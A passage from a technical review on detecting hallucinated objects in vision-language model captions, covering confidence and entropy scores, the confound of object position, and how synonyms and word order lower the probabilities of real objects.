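| InstructBLIP-7B | 26.2% | 81.1% | 82.5% | 61.0% | 62.1% |
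| Qwen3-VL-8B | 20.8% | 66.5% | 68.5% | 35.7% | 38.9% |
| InternVL2-8B | 18.3% | 64.3% | 65.8% | 30.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 15.1% | 65.4% | 67.3% | 27.0% | 29.7% |
| **Average** | 21.4% | 70.3% | 71.9% | 41.0% | 42.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.3% | 68.2% | 70.8% | 37.4% | 42.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 15.0% | 66.9% | 69.0% | 28.9% | 31.3% |

Token confidence and entropy both detect hallucinated objects better than random guessing on all eight models. On average, the AUPRC for entropy is about twice that of guessing. These results are modest. By comparison, the best score based on internal signals averaged 81.3% AUROC on the same captions.

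The difference in confidence between hallucinated and real objects comes from the image, at least in large part. Chen and colleagues replaced each image with a blank grey one, kept the original caption and computed the scores again. NLL and entropy then identified hallucinated objects no better, or barely better, than guessing. If hallucinated objects got lower probabilities only because their names were rarer, the scores would still have told them apart without the original image.

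The caption's wording also affects entropy. In *First Logit Boosting*, Ha, Baek and So (2026) found that nouns name real objects more often after an opening "The" than after "A" or other sentence openings, and that entropy falls after "The". They attribute this to "The" tending to refer back to something the caption has already named. After "A man sits on a bench with his dog. The", only a few nouns are likely, so the entropy is low for a grammatical reason. Most of these cases are repeat mentions, which Chen and colleagues leave out.

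### Why do the scores work better on some models?

NLL and entropy reach 81% to 82% AUROC on InstructBLIP but only 64% to 69% on Qwen3-VL, InternVL2 and Gemma 4. Chen and colleagues do not explain this gap, though their results rule out some simple explanations.

The underlying language model cannot fully explain why entropy detects hallucinated objects better in some models than in others. InstructBLIP and both LLaVA models use Vicuna, but entropy's AUROC is about nine points lower on LLaVA. Unlike LLaVA, InstructBLIP uses the prompt text to compute its image representation. But InternVL2 also brings language into its image representation, in a different way, and it has the lowest AUROCs of the six models.

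InstructBLIP's hallucinations may just be easier to detect. All seven detectors in the comparison had their highest AUROC on InstructBLIP, and so did a baseline that uses only an object's position in the caption. Since that baseline doesn't use output probabilities, something special about InstructBLIP's probabilities is unlikely to be the cause.

The high figure also depends on how researchers run the test. Fieback and colleagues' entropy classifier reached only 65.5% on the same model. Their captions came from nucleus sampling and contained far fewer hallucinations (10.4% of objects, compared with 26.2% here). Because results for one model vary this much, it is hard to say how much of the gap between models would remain under a different set-up.

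Labelling errors could also account for part of the gap. When Chen and colleagues used Claude to filter out miscounted words, three models lost 10–15% of their objects. Those models, Qwen3-VL, InternVL2 and Gemma 4, are also the three on which NLL and entropy do worst. These models' "hallucinated" objects therefore probably include many harmless words.

Suppose that a third of the objects labelled hallucinated for Qwen3-VL are harmless, that the other labels are right and that the errors are unrelated to entropy. By the formula for random labelling errors, the measured AUROC of 68.5% would then correspond to a true one of about 78%. A third is conceivable because it would be about 7% of all objects, less than the filter removed. The detectors' relative performance on each model held up after filtering, but that is weak evidence about the gap between models.

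A last possible explanation for the low AUROCs is that better models make subtler mistakes. The three models with low AUROCs hallucinate less than LLaVA and InstructBLIP, so they may no longer make the obvious errors. But the two newer versions do not fit this explanation well. InternVL3.5 hallucinates less than InternVL2, yet its AUROC for entropy is 3.2 points higher. Qwen3.5 hallucinates slightly more than Qwen3-VL, and its AUROC for entropy is 2.3 points higher.

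### Other prompts and images

The results change little with the prompt. Chen and colleagues also asked the models to begin with the most obvious objects and then describe smaller background details. The AUROC of NLL and entropy changed by at most 2.5 points on LLaVA-1.5-13B, InstructBLIP, Qwen3-VL, InternVL2 and Gemma 4. Sampling at a temperature of 1 with three random seeds gave the same trends as greedy decoding.

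A different set of images had a much larger effect. The table compares entropy on COCO with entropy on 5,000 images from Objects365.

| Model | Hallucinated share, COCO | Hallucinated share, Objects365 | Entropy AUROC, COCO | Entropy AUROC, Objects365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 22.8% | 36.8% | 73.6% | 69.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 25.1% | 39.2% | 73.4% | 69.9% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 26.2% | 34.4% | 82.5% | 73.8% |
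| Qwen3-VL-8B | 20.8% | 43.7% | 68.5% | 56.7% |
| InternVL2-8B | 18.3% | 37.1% | 65.8% | 58.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 15.1% | 41.3% | 67.3% | 58.1% |
| **Average** | 21.4% | 38.8% | 71.9% | 64.4% |

Outside COCO, entropy is only 7 to 8 points better than guessing on Qwen3-VL, InternVL2 and Gemma 4. NLL is slightly worse, at 56% to 58%. Testing these models only on COCO would therefore overstate how well the scores work on other data.

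These labels may also be unreliable. Objects365 has no human captions that could reveal objects the annotators missed. The share of objects labelled hallucinated at least doubled for the three newer models and nearly tripled for Gemma 4, but rose by only one to two thirds for the older models. Gemma 4 may really hallucinate that much more on these images. But if newer models name more of the small objects that annotators overlook, CHAIR would count those real objects as hallucinated. That would produce the same pattern and would be enough by itself to lower the AUROC for entropy.

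### What does an AUROC of 72% mean in use?

Flagging doubtful objects requires choosing a score threshold. Suppose a set of captions contains 1,000 object mentions, 210 hallucinated and 790 real, which is close to the average mix in the COCO results. Suppose also that the two groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width.

An AUROC of 72% then means that the centres of the two curves are 0.82 standard deviations apart. The threshold must be at the centre of the hallucinated objects' curve to catch half of them. About 20.5% of the real objects score above that threshold, so the detector flags 105 of the 210 hallucinated objects and about 160 real ones.

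Moving the threshold gives these results:

| Hallucinations caught | Hallucinated objects flagged | Real objects flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 53 | 53 | 50% |
| 50% | 105 | 162 | 39% |
| 75% | 158 | 348 | 31% |
| 90% | 189 | 534 | 26% |

Flagging objects at random would mean flagging 395 real objects to catch half of the hallucinations, so using the score avoids more than half of these false alarms. Even so, in a caption with ten objects, two of them hallucinated, this threshold would on average flag one hallucinated object and one or two real ones, and a reader would have to look at the image to tell them apart.

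The bell curves are an assumption, but they fit the measured averages well. With this mix and an AUROC of 72%, they imply an AUPRC between 41% and 42%. The measured average AUPRC for entropy was 42.2%, with an AUROC of 71.9%.

The number of false alarms depends heavily on the model. With the same 1,000 mentions and assumption, catching half of the hallucinations would mean also flagging about 74 real objects for InstructBLIP (AUROC 82.5%) and about 220 for InternVL2 (AUROC 65.8%).

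## Why do hallucinated objects come late in captions, and how much does position explain?

Vision-language models tend to name hallucinated objects later in a caption than real ones. On COCO, an object's position in the caption detects hallucinations better than negative log-likelihood (NLL) or entropy, even though position contains no information about the image or the words. Late position might therefore explain part of the link between low probability and hallucination, but the evidence suggests that it doesn't explain all of it.

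### How strong is the pattern?

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues measured position by dividing an object's place in the description by the description's length:

positioning score = index of the object's token ÷ number of tokens in the description

The caption about the man and his dog has 25 tokens if each word and punctuation mark counts as one. "Man" is the second token, so its score is 0.08, and "backpack" is the twentieth, with a score of 0.80.

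The researchers hand-labelled the objects in 200 MiniGPT-4 descriptions and found that the hallucinated ones clustered near the end. They found the same pattern in a set of 5,000 COCO images, in short captions from models such as OFA and BLIP-2, and in hand-labelled descriptions of images from two other collections.

They also measured the share of late objects that were hallucinated. Across six models of the time, it ranged from 22.7% for MiniGPT-4 to 44.2% for LLaMA-Adapter. Among objects with above-average NLL, the share was lower for every model, ranging from 10.3% to 22.9%. This comparison is loose because one group may contain far more objects than the other.

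In *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, Sun, Atarashi and colleagues (2025) examined 16,000 InstructBLIP captions in which people had marked each passage as accurate, inaccurate, analysis or unsure. Inaccurate passages, which include wrong relationships between objects as well as invented objects, were mostly in the later parts of the captions. The annotators marked speculative remarks as analysis, so this pattern is not just a result of CHAIR counting hypothetical people as hallucinated.

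In 2026, Chen and colleagues found that hallucinated objects came later in captions than real ones for all six of their main models. The difference was large for the Vicuna-based models (InstructBLIP and the two LLaVA models) and smaller for Qwen3-VL, InternVL2 and Gemma 4. On Objects365, the difference was even smaller for Qwen3-VL and InternVL2.

### What could cause it?

Hallucinated objects may come late because errors build on earlier errors. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a description starts close to the image, and that wrong statements and uncertainty then accumulate and mislead the model. They call this plausible but do not test it. Sun and colleagues also suggest a snowball effect, in which one hallucination draws the model's attention and leads to related ones. After inventing a backpack, for example, a model might add a water bottle in its side pocket. Mentioning real objects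 could have a similar effect. Chen and colleagues note that a model may infer new objects from those it has already named, such as a helmet from a bicycle.

The object-naming task by Chen, Ma and colleagues partly tests this. The model had to name the objects in five boxes, and the researchers compared its accuracy when its input included its own earlier answers and when it included the correct answers instead. The table shows results for images from datasets' training splits.

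| Objects in the five boxes | LLaVA-13B, own answers | LLaVA-13B, correct answers | LLaVA-34B, own answers | LLaVA-34B, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random mix | 31.5% | 35.0% | 52.8% | 56.4% |
| all the same class | 73.3% | 94.3% | 85.2% | 95.8% |
| all different classes | 11.5% | 16.0% | 33.9% | 25.3% |

Correct earlier answers helped most when all five objects were of the same class, but there the model could succeed by copying the previous answer. The gains were small for a random mix, and the larger model did worse with five different classes. Earlier errors therefore matter somewhat in this task, but they do not seem to be the main cause of later ones. This may not hold for detailed captions, which are much longer than a list of five names.

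A second possible cause is that the image has less influence as the text gets longer. Zohrabi and colleagues measured attention, the weights that determine how much the model draws on each image patch and earlier token. In the middle layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, attention to the image fell as the caption went on, for real and hallucinated objects alike. It also fell quickly in the first ten layers, but stayed fairly stable in the last ten.

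Attention to the image also doesn't directly measure how much the image influences the next word. Sun and colleagues measured that influence more directly by having LLaVA-1.5-7B caption an image, then running the same caption through the model without the image and comparing the two distributions at each token. Many of the distributions hardly changed. But they tested only one image, and many tokens in any caption are easy to predict from the text alone. The image's influence was also strongest near the start of each sentence, rather than declining steadily over the whole caption.

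In another test, the model wrote 500 descriptions and was then asked whether each object it had mentioned was in the image. In about 10% of cases it answered no, and a combination of three object-detection tools usually supported that answer. The model could therefore often recognise that an object it had described was absent, so poor vision cannot fully explain these errors. However, the test did not compare objects mentioned early in a description with those mentioned late.

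Strengthening a model's attention to the image also seems to reduce hallucinations. Zohrabi and colleagues did this during caption generation with a method called PAI, using greedy decoding. The hallucinated share of objects fell from 15.2% to 9.1% on LLaVA-1.5, but only from 15.9% to 13.9% on Shikra and from 9.8% to 9.3% on MiniGPT-4. This suggests that too little attention to the image contributes to hallucinations in some models, but it does not show that fading attention makes them come late.

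Sun and colleagues also suggest that models follow templates learned in training. LLaVA-1.5 tends to open with "This image features" and start a later paragraph with "In addition to", which calls for more objects whether or not the image has any. Three published LLaVA-1.5 captions show how this might work, each with a list of objects near the end. Zohrabi and colleagues reproduce two of them. One puts a bowl, a cup and a spoon next to a cake, and the other puts a bowl, a cup and a bottle near some laptops. The detector HaloProbe flagged every object in both lists. The third, reproduced by Chen and colleagues, lists a bowl, a cup, a bottle and a spoon in a converted garage. The researchers chose these captions to illustrate hallucination or its detection, so the captions do not show how common such lists are.

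As a last explanation, Chen and colleagues suggest that models name large, obvious objects first and small ones later. Small objects are harder to recognise, so the model gets more of them wrong. If so, the errors come from the difficulty of the objects named late, not from their position.

Three results fit this explanation. When Chen and colleagues told the models to begin with the most obvious objects, position predicted hallucinations better on all three newer models, with AUROC rising by 1.7 to 3.2 points. Hallucinations also cluster late in short captions, even though a single sentence leaves little room for errors to accumulate or for the image's influence to fade. Finally, position had a weak effect in the object-naming task, where the researchers chose the order of the objects.

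These explanations can all be true at once. The evidence for the order of description bears most directly on position. The evidence for the influence of text is good, but it mostly concerns why models hallucinate at all.

### Position as a detector

Chen and colleagues tested position alone as a detector. They scored each object by how many tokens into the caption its first token appears, treating later objects as more suspect. In the caption about the man and his dog, this score ranks the backpack as more suspect than all four real objects, for an AUROC of 100%, compared with 75% for the probabilities in that example.

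The table shows how well position identified hallucinated objects in the same captions that the researchers used to test NLL and entropy. The lead is the AUROC of unnormalized position minus the AUROC of entropy, in percentage points.

| Model | Position, COCO | Normalized position, COCO | Lead over entropy, COCO | Position, Objects365 | Lead over entropy, Objects365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 83.2% | 84.6% | 9.6 | 72.1% | 2.7 |
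| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 83.4% | 84.7% | 10.0 | 72.9% | 3.0 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 88.5% | 88.7% | 6.0 | 75.8% | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.9% | 74.2% | 5.4 | 56.8% | 0.1 |
| InternVL2-8B | 77.0% | 77.8% | 11.2 | 62.3% | 3.9 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 72.2% | 72.7% | 4.9 | 56.2% | −1.9 |
| **Average** | 79.7% | 80.5% | 7.8 | 66.0% | 1.6 |

On COCO, a randomly chosen hallucinated object comes later in its caption than a randomly chosen real object about four times out of five. Position had a higher AUROC than both NLL and entropy on every model, including Qwen3.5 (78.3%) and InternVL3.5 (76.3%). On the two LLaVA models, normalized position also had a higher AUROC than all five internal-signal scores in the comparison.

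The effect is weaker on the newer models than on those that use Vicuna, but it has not declined steadily, since position's AUROC is 4.4 points higher on Qwen3.5 than on Qwen3-VL.

Position's advantage over entropy is less clear by AUPRC. Position averages 45.5% on the six main models and entropy 42.2%, but entropy does better on Qwen3-VL, Gemma 4 and InternVL3.5. On Objects365, the two are nearly level by either measure, with entropy slightly ahead by AUPRC (53.1% to 52.5%).

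Position is also less useful in practice than its AUROC suggests. It marks the last object in every caption as the most suspect, even when the whole caption is correct, and the score would be the same for any image. Normalized position also can't guide the model as it writes, because computing it requires the complete caption.

Chen and colleagues recommend that researchers report a position-only baseline for every new detector. If position alone scores 79.7% on COCO, a detector that scores 80% may have learned little about the image.

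### Does low confidence just mean a late position?

Chen and colleagues calculated how closely each score's ranking of objects matched the order in which the objects appeared, to see which detectors resemble position. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, the rank correlation with position was at least 0.70 for four of the five internal-signal scores and at most 0.43 for NLL and entropy.

The blank-image test also suggests that the confidence scores do not mainly track position. Every object kept its position in the caption, so if they did, NLL and entropy would have kept much of their accuracy, but they did not.

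Correlations cannot show whether moving an object would change its score. Chen and colleagues therefore edited the captions in two ways and computed the scores again:

- **Removal:** They deleted all the complete sentences before the one with the object. This moves the object towards the start, but it also takes away the content of the earlier text.
- **Replacement:** They swapped those sentences for neutral ones of similar length. This takes away most of the content but leaves the object in nearly the same position.

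Suppose we want to test "backpack" in the caption about the man and his dog. Deleting the first sentence moves the word from the twentieth token to the tenth. We could instead replace that sentence with one from the researchers' list: "The overall composition of the image is quite balanced." Both sentences have nine words and a full stop, so "backpack" remains the twentieth token, but the man, the bench and the dog are gone.

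A score that depends only on position should fall after removal and stay the same after replacement. For scores that change in both cases, the share of the change due to position is roughly

(change after removal − change after replacement) ÷ change after removal

For example, if removal lowers a score by 1.00 standard deviation and replacement lowers it by 0.07, position accounts for 93% of the fall.

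The researchers ran this test on objects in the fifth sentence or later, so there was enough text to remove. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, the four scores that correlated with position all fell after the text was removed. The table shows what share of each drop was due to position.

| Score | What it measures | Share due to position |
|---|---|---|
| CL | similarity between the object's token and the image patches | 20% |
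| GLSim | similarity between the object's token and both the image and the prompt | 67% |
| SVAR | attention from the object's token to the image | 93% |
| PAS | attention from the object's token to the earlier caption | 98% |

The two attention-based scores therefore depend almost entirely on position in this test. That makes sense for PAS, which adds up attention to the caption so far, because few words come before an object near the start. The fifth internal-signal score, IC, did not fall. It uses only the model's representations of the image, which the caption does not affect.

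When an object was moved earlier in the caption, its NLL and entropy rose or hardly changed, so the model tended to be less confident about it. About 46% of the average rise in NLL was due to position alone, while entropy depended more on the content of the missing text.

Chen and colleagues suggest that this happens because NLL and entropy are sensitive to how well a word fits the text before it. For example, "backpack" is easy to predict after sentences about a street, a bench and a bicycle, but its probability falls when those sentences are removed.

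This makes it unlikely that objects get low confidence simply because they come late. If they did, moving an object earlier should have raised its confidence. The earlier text seems to raise the model's confidence in late objects, including hallucinated ones.

The edited captions are somewhat unnatural because they start abruptly or with generic remarks, and the researchers had only eight replacement sentences to choose from. But the overall pattern was similar on the other models. The main difference was that on Qwen3-VL, InternVL2 and Gemma 4, the internal-signal scores depended less directly on position.

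### Asking for the smallest objects first

If position predicts hallucinations because models name obvious objects first, it should stop predicting them when models use a different order. Chen and colleagues tested this by asking the models to start with the smallest, least obvious or hardest-to-see things and then describe the most prominent objects. They note that this order could help people who rely on descriptions because they cannot see well.

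On LLaVA-1.5-13B, hallucinated objects came much earlier than before, and the AUPRC of position dropped to about the level of NLL and entropy. The two attention-based scores, SVAR and PAS, performed close to chance and fell behind the other three internal-signal scores. Position and the attention-based scores also lost much of their advantage on LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP, but the drop was smaller on the three newer models.

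The main comparison includes only objects that appear in both the original and new captions for the same image. Each object has the same CHAIR label in both captions, so only its position changes. The comparison shows that the model can hallucinate the same object early or late in a caption.

This comparison is a less decisive test of why hallucinations usually come late. If accumulated text leads a model to invent an object, that object may disappear when the order changes, which excludes it from the comparison. The researchers also looked at all the objects in both sets of captions, and position again lost much of its advantage on many of the models. But asking for hard-to-see things could encourage a model to invent some at the start. The results therefore support the explanation based on the order of description but don't rule out the others.

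A detector that relies on position will have the same weakness. From LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions, Zohrabi and colleagues collected hallucinated objects that came unusually early (positions 10 to 30) and real ones that came unusually late (positions 110 to 130). A classifier with ordinary training labeled only 52.7% of them correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. HaloProbe, whose training discourages it from relying on position, labeled 62.3% correctly.

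### How position can reverse a trend

Position can also make other signals misleading, including attention to the image. In LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions of 5,000 COCO images, hallucinated objects had lower attention to the image on average than real ones, which fits the common assumption that models attend less to the image when they hallucinate. But when Zohrabi and colleagues compared objects at the same position, the hallucinated ones usually had as much attention to the image as the real ones, or more.

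This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group reverses when the groups are combined. An invented example shows how it works:

| | Attention, early objects | Attention, late objects | Share that come early | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.30 | 0.10 | 80% | 0.26 |
| Hallucinated | 0.32 | 0.12 | 20% | 0.16 |

Hallucinated objects get slightly more attention both early and late. But attention falls over the course of the caption, and most hallucinated objects come late, so their overall average is much lower. For each group, the average is

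average attention = Σ (share of the group's objects at position t) × (their average attention at t)

The two groups have different shares at each position, so their averages can differ even if attention says nothing about which objects are hallucinated.

Repetition also affects the comparison, but in the opposite direction, because models attend more to the image when they first mention an object. Captions repeat real objects more often, so hallucinated objects at a given position are more likely to be first mentions, which raises their average attention to the image. When Zohrabi and colleagues compared only first mentions at the same position, the difference in attention between real and hallucinated objects largely disappeared.

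Average attention to the image is therefore a poor sign of hallucination after controlling for position and repetition. Attention in individual layers and heads (the parallel attention units within a layer) can still be informative. HaloProbe uses this finer-grained attention and loses much of its accuracy without it.

It would be useful to run the same check on confidence scores by comparing the NLL or entropy of real and hallucinated objects at the same position, using first mentions only. Chen and colleagues leave out repeats, so repetition cannot distort their results, but position still could. Neither they nor Zohrabi and colleagues report such a comparison.

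The closest result comes from HaloProbe. Its classifier reached an AUROC of 81.7% with only position and repetition as useful inputs, and 82.8% with entropy and two other confidence measures added. This small gain may understate what confidence can add, because HaloProbe replaced the attention inputs with random noise instead of removing them. The classifier therefore had to learn to use three confidence measures among 4,096 meaningless numbers.

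By a rough estimate from the published figures for LLaVA-1.5-13B, position could explain up to 14 of the 24 points by which entropy's AUROC beats guessing. Position has an AUROC of 83.2%, and its correlation with entropy is at most 0.43. If the scores followed bell curves and entropy were related to hallucination only through position, entropy's AUROC would be at most about 64%, but it is 73.6%. A complete reversal like the one for attention is therefore unlikely.

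Some of those 14 points may be informative. If late objects tend to be small and hard to see, a model's uncertainty about them may reflect that difficulty, and comparing objects only at the same position would remove some of this information.

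## Why can an object that is in the image get a low probability?

In the caption about the man and his dog, the word "bicycle" has a probability of 0.35, lower than the 0.40 for "backpack", even though the bicycle is in the image and the backpack is hallucinated. This can happen because a token's probability measures how likely the word is to come next, not how likely the object is to be in the image. A model may have strong evidence of a bicycle and still give "bicycle" a low probability because other words would also fit at that point.

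### Words compete, but objects do not

The probabilities that different objects are present can add up to more than 1, because an image can contain a man, a bench, a dog and a bicycle at once, but the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to 1. Suppose a model detects five objects with certainty and is equally likely to start a sentence with any of them. Each name then gets a probability of at most 0.20, so whichever one the model writes has an NLL of at least log 5, or 1.61 nats, which is higher than the hallucinated backpack's 0.92.

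The order of mention is one of several choices that affect the score. After "A man sits on a bench with his dog. A", the model's distribution might have looked like this (the numbers are again invented):

| Next token | Probability | What the model would be doing differently |
|---|---|---|
| bicycle | 0.35 | nothing, as this is the word it wrote |
| bike | 0.20 | using a synonym |
| red | 0.15 | putting an adjective before the noun |
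| mountain | 0.05 | being more specific ("mountain bike") |
| shop | 0.15 | naming another real object first |
| motorcycle | 0.05 | naming a different vehicle |
| all others | 0.05 | various |

Of the 0.65 probability that did not go to "bicycle", 0.55 went to words compatible with a bicycle being in the image. Only the probability on "motorcycle" clearly indicates uncertainty about what is leaning against the wall.

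We can split the word's probability into three factors:

P(word) = P(naming an object now) × P(choosing this object) × P(using this word for it)

If "red" and "all others" count as not naming an object yet, the factors are 0.80, 0.75 and 0.58, which multiply to 0.35. The NLL of 1.05 nats is the sum of the factors' negative logs, and the choice of word alone contributes 0.54. Doubt about whether the object exists can affect only the middle factor, which also reflects doubt about which object to mention first. Most of the remaining uncertainty is what Xiao and Wang call aleatoric, because several continuations fit the image equally well.

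An adjective can also shift the uncertainty to a different token, as "an" did before "umbrella". If the model had written "red" first, "bicycle" might then have had a probability of 0.90.

### One object, several names

Suppose a model is describing a breakfast table and gives the next token a probability of 0.40 for "cup", 0.35 for "mug", 0.20 for "glass" and 0.05 for something else. The NLL of "cup" is 0.92 nats, the same as for the hallucinated backpack, and the entropy is 1.21 nats (counting "something else" as one token). But the three names for a drinking vessel have a combined probability of 0.95. If they count as one answer, the NLL falls to 0.05 nats and the entropy to 0.20. The other 1.01 nats of entropy come from uncertainty about which of the three names to use.

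Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, described this problem in language models that choose from a list of answers. "Computer" and "PC" can name the same thing, but they share a limited amount of probability, so the right answer may lose because a synonym that isn't on the list takes some of its share. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures the loss for each answer as

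loss = P(all names for the answer) − P(the listed name)

For "cup", the loss is 0.95 − 0.40, or 0.55. The competition cannot change a model's choice on a multiple-choice question if the probability on unlisted strings is smaller than the gap between the top two answers. A hallucination detector has no such guarantee, because it compares objects from different captions and different points in a sentence. A couch, which could also be called a "sofa", will tend to look more doubtful than a giraffe, which has only one common name.

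### How the article changes the entropy

The words just before a noun can change its entropy almost as much as hallucination does. Ha and colleagues measured the entropy at nouns in LLaVA-1.5's descriptions of images from AMBER, a hallucination benchmark:

| Nouns | Average entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| after "The" or "the" | 2.00 |
| after any other word | 2.43 |
| after "A" or "a" | 3.19 |
| real objects | 1.95 |
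| hallucinated objects | 3.27 |

The entropy gap between "A" and "The" is 1.19 nats, compared with 1.32 nats between hallucinated and real objects. Part of the article gap exists because hallucinated objects are more common after "A". Of the nouns the researchers could label as real or hallucinated, 22.5% were hallucinated after "A" and 5.8% after "The". If entropy depended only on whether an object was real, this difference would produce a gap of about 0.22 nats (0.167 × 1.32), less than a fifth of the measured gap. This estimate is rough because most of the nouns had neither label.

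The remaining difference probably arises because "A" usually introduces something new, so many nouns could follow it, while "The" often refers to something already mentioned. Scoring only first mentions therefore leaves mostly objects that follow "a" or "an", where entropy tends to be high even for real objects. Earlier sentences also affect an object's NLL, which changed when Chen and colleagues removed or replaced those sentences without changing the image or the object's name.

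### Asking whether the object is there

A yes/no question avoids most of these problems. The answer doesn't depend on the order of objects or the choice of synonym, so the probability of "Yes" is much closer to the probability that the object is in the image.

A model's captions and its yes/no answers can conflict. When asked whether the objects it had just named in its captions were in the image, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "no" for about 10% of them. Sun and colleagues suggest that its yes/no answers were more reliable than its captions partly because LLaVA's training included questions in a fixed format. They also warn that yes/no benchmarks may underestimate how often a model hallucinates in captions.

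However, questioning the model does not catch every hallucinated object. CHAIR labels 15% to 25% of this model's objects as hallucinated, depending on the counting method. Even if every "no" had been about a hallucinated object, the model would probably have confirmed many other hallucinated ones. This comparison is rough because Sun and colleagues did not limit themselves to COCO's categories.

In *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026) tested how well different scores detect wrong answers by twelve vision-language models to questions about images. One score is the probability the model gives to "True" when it is shown its own answer and asked whether it is true or false. Another, kernel language entropy, measures how much ten sampled answers differ in meaning. The table gives the AUROC of each score. The researchers computed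 entropy both at the low temperature they used for answers and at a temperature of 1, which spreads the probability more widely.

| Score | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Highest token entropy, answer temperature | 62% | 56% |
| Highest token entropy, temperature of 1 | 75% | 57% |
| Probability of "True" | 69% | 72% |
| Kernel language entropy | 76% | 74% |

Entropy at the higher temperature nearly matched the best score on short answers but was close to guessing on long ones. We would expect this if having many ways to word an answer obscures the model's uncertainty about the facts. But these scores apply to whole answers, and a long answer also contains many tokens unrelated to its mistake, so the results don't show how much wording affects the score of a single object.

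### Adding up the synonyms

One fix is to add up the probabilities that the model has already computed for words with the same meaning. *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (Cao, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that groups the tokens in the model's vocabulary before the model writes anything. It groups them by the similarity of their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. Then, each time the model writes a token, the method adds up the probabilities of all the tokens in that token's group, such as "TV" and "television". It also includes tokens that begin the text the model went on to write, so "tele" counts towards "television".

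The researchers tested this on six language models answering factual questions without images. The AUROC was higher than with the plain answer probability by 3.2 to 5.7 percentage points on Natural Questions, 1.9 to 3.3 on WebQuestions and 1.1 to 2.2 on TriviaQA. On Natural Questions, most of the gain came from the groups of similar tokens.

The groups are the same in every context, which is a problem for words with several meanings, such as "glass", which can be a drinking vessel or the material of a window. Cao and colleagues expect this to do limited harm, because a model gives little probability to words that make no sense in context. For captions, groups that are too broad may be a larger risk. If "fork" and "knife" were in the same group, adding their probabilities would hide uncertainty about which one is on the table.

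In the multiple-choice setting, *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices* found that recovering lost probability, by getting a model to put more of it on the listed answers, did not always make the model more accurate.

### Comparing only rival claims

Adding up the probabilities of synonyms doesn't account for uncertainty about what to mention first. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024) introduced claim-conditioned probability (CCP), which deals with both synonyms and order. In the paper's example, a model is writing about someone's education. It may split its probability between giving the year of graduation and the field of study, between the words "art" and "painting", or between "painting" and "acting". Only the last of these suggests that the model may get a fact wrong.

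To separate them, the program takes the ten most probable words at a step and puts each one in place of the written word. An entailment model, which judges how two texts relate in meaning, then compares each new text with the original. If the new text implies the original, the word counts as having the same meaning. If it contradicts the original, the word is a rival claim. If it does neither, the program ignores the word. The score is

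CCP = P(words with the same meaning) ÷ P(words with the same meaning or rival claims)

In the bicycle example, "bike" means the same as "bicycle", and "motorcycle" names a competing object. An entailment model would probably treat "red", "mountain" and "shop" as neutral. If we ignore the unlisted words, CCP is 0.55 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.92, so the bicycle is no longer wrongly flagged as a hallucination.

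Fadeeva and colleagues tested CCP on biographies written by language models. On 100 hand-checked claims from Vicuna 13B, its AUROC was 78%, compared with 69% for entropy and 67% for the probability of the written words. FactScore, which checks claims against Wikipedia, reached 72%. A hundred claims is a small sample, but CCP also had the highest AUROC on all four English-language models when the claims were labeled automatically, by 4 to 7 points.

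Some of this advantage would not carry over to objects. CCP ignores function words such as "the" and "of", which added 3 points in the biographies, but a detector that scores only the object's name already ignores them.

*Kernel Token Contradiction* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2026), a newer study of text, compared CCP with a new method on 16 language models. CCP had the best overall AUROC, but among the most suspicious claims its precision averaged 69%, compared with 78% for the new method. The new method replaces the entailment model with word statistics from Wikipedia. It counts two tokens as rivals if they often have the same neighbours, because such tokens can take each other's place, as "699" and "499" can in a price. This added 5.6% to generation time, while CCP, with similar accuracy, added 46% even on a graphics processor.

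### Would the repairs work on captions?

Researchers do not appear to have tested either synonym sums or CCP on objects in captions. *TruthLens* (2026), a hallucination detector for captions, and the comparison by Chen and colleagues both use plain NLL and entropy as their output-only baselines. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) allows for synonyms, but in a score based on internal signals. Its method finds the image patches that get the most attention from an object's token, converts each patch into its most likely word, and accepts a close match such as "vehicle" for "car".

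*Revisit What You See* (2025) comes closer by restricting the output distribution to 176 object words, which removes any doubt about whether a noun or an adjective comes next. It compares the top real object with the top hallucinated one at each step and finds that supplying the image raises the real object's probability relative to the hallucinated one's. However, the paper studies how to guide the model's writing, not how to flag objects.

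CCP does have a test on vision-language models, but for answering questions. Hoche, Brellmann and Franchi (2026), in *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation*, ran it on seven models and four sets of questions about images:

| Question set | CCP AUROC | Entropy AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| OKVQA | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| VizWiz | 64.0% | 65.0% |
| VQA-RAD | 62.1% | 64.2% |
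| AdVQA | 63.1% | 61.2% |

CCP was no better than entropy overall, and writing and scoring an answer took more than three times as long with it. A question already settles what the answer is about, so CCP may have had little uncertainty about the order of claims to remove. Captions leave that order much more open, so the gain could be larger there. Suppose that entropy is normally distributed among real objects and among hallucinated ones, and that wording and order cause half of the variance within each group. Removing that half would raise an AUROC of 72% to about 80%.

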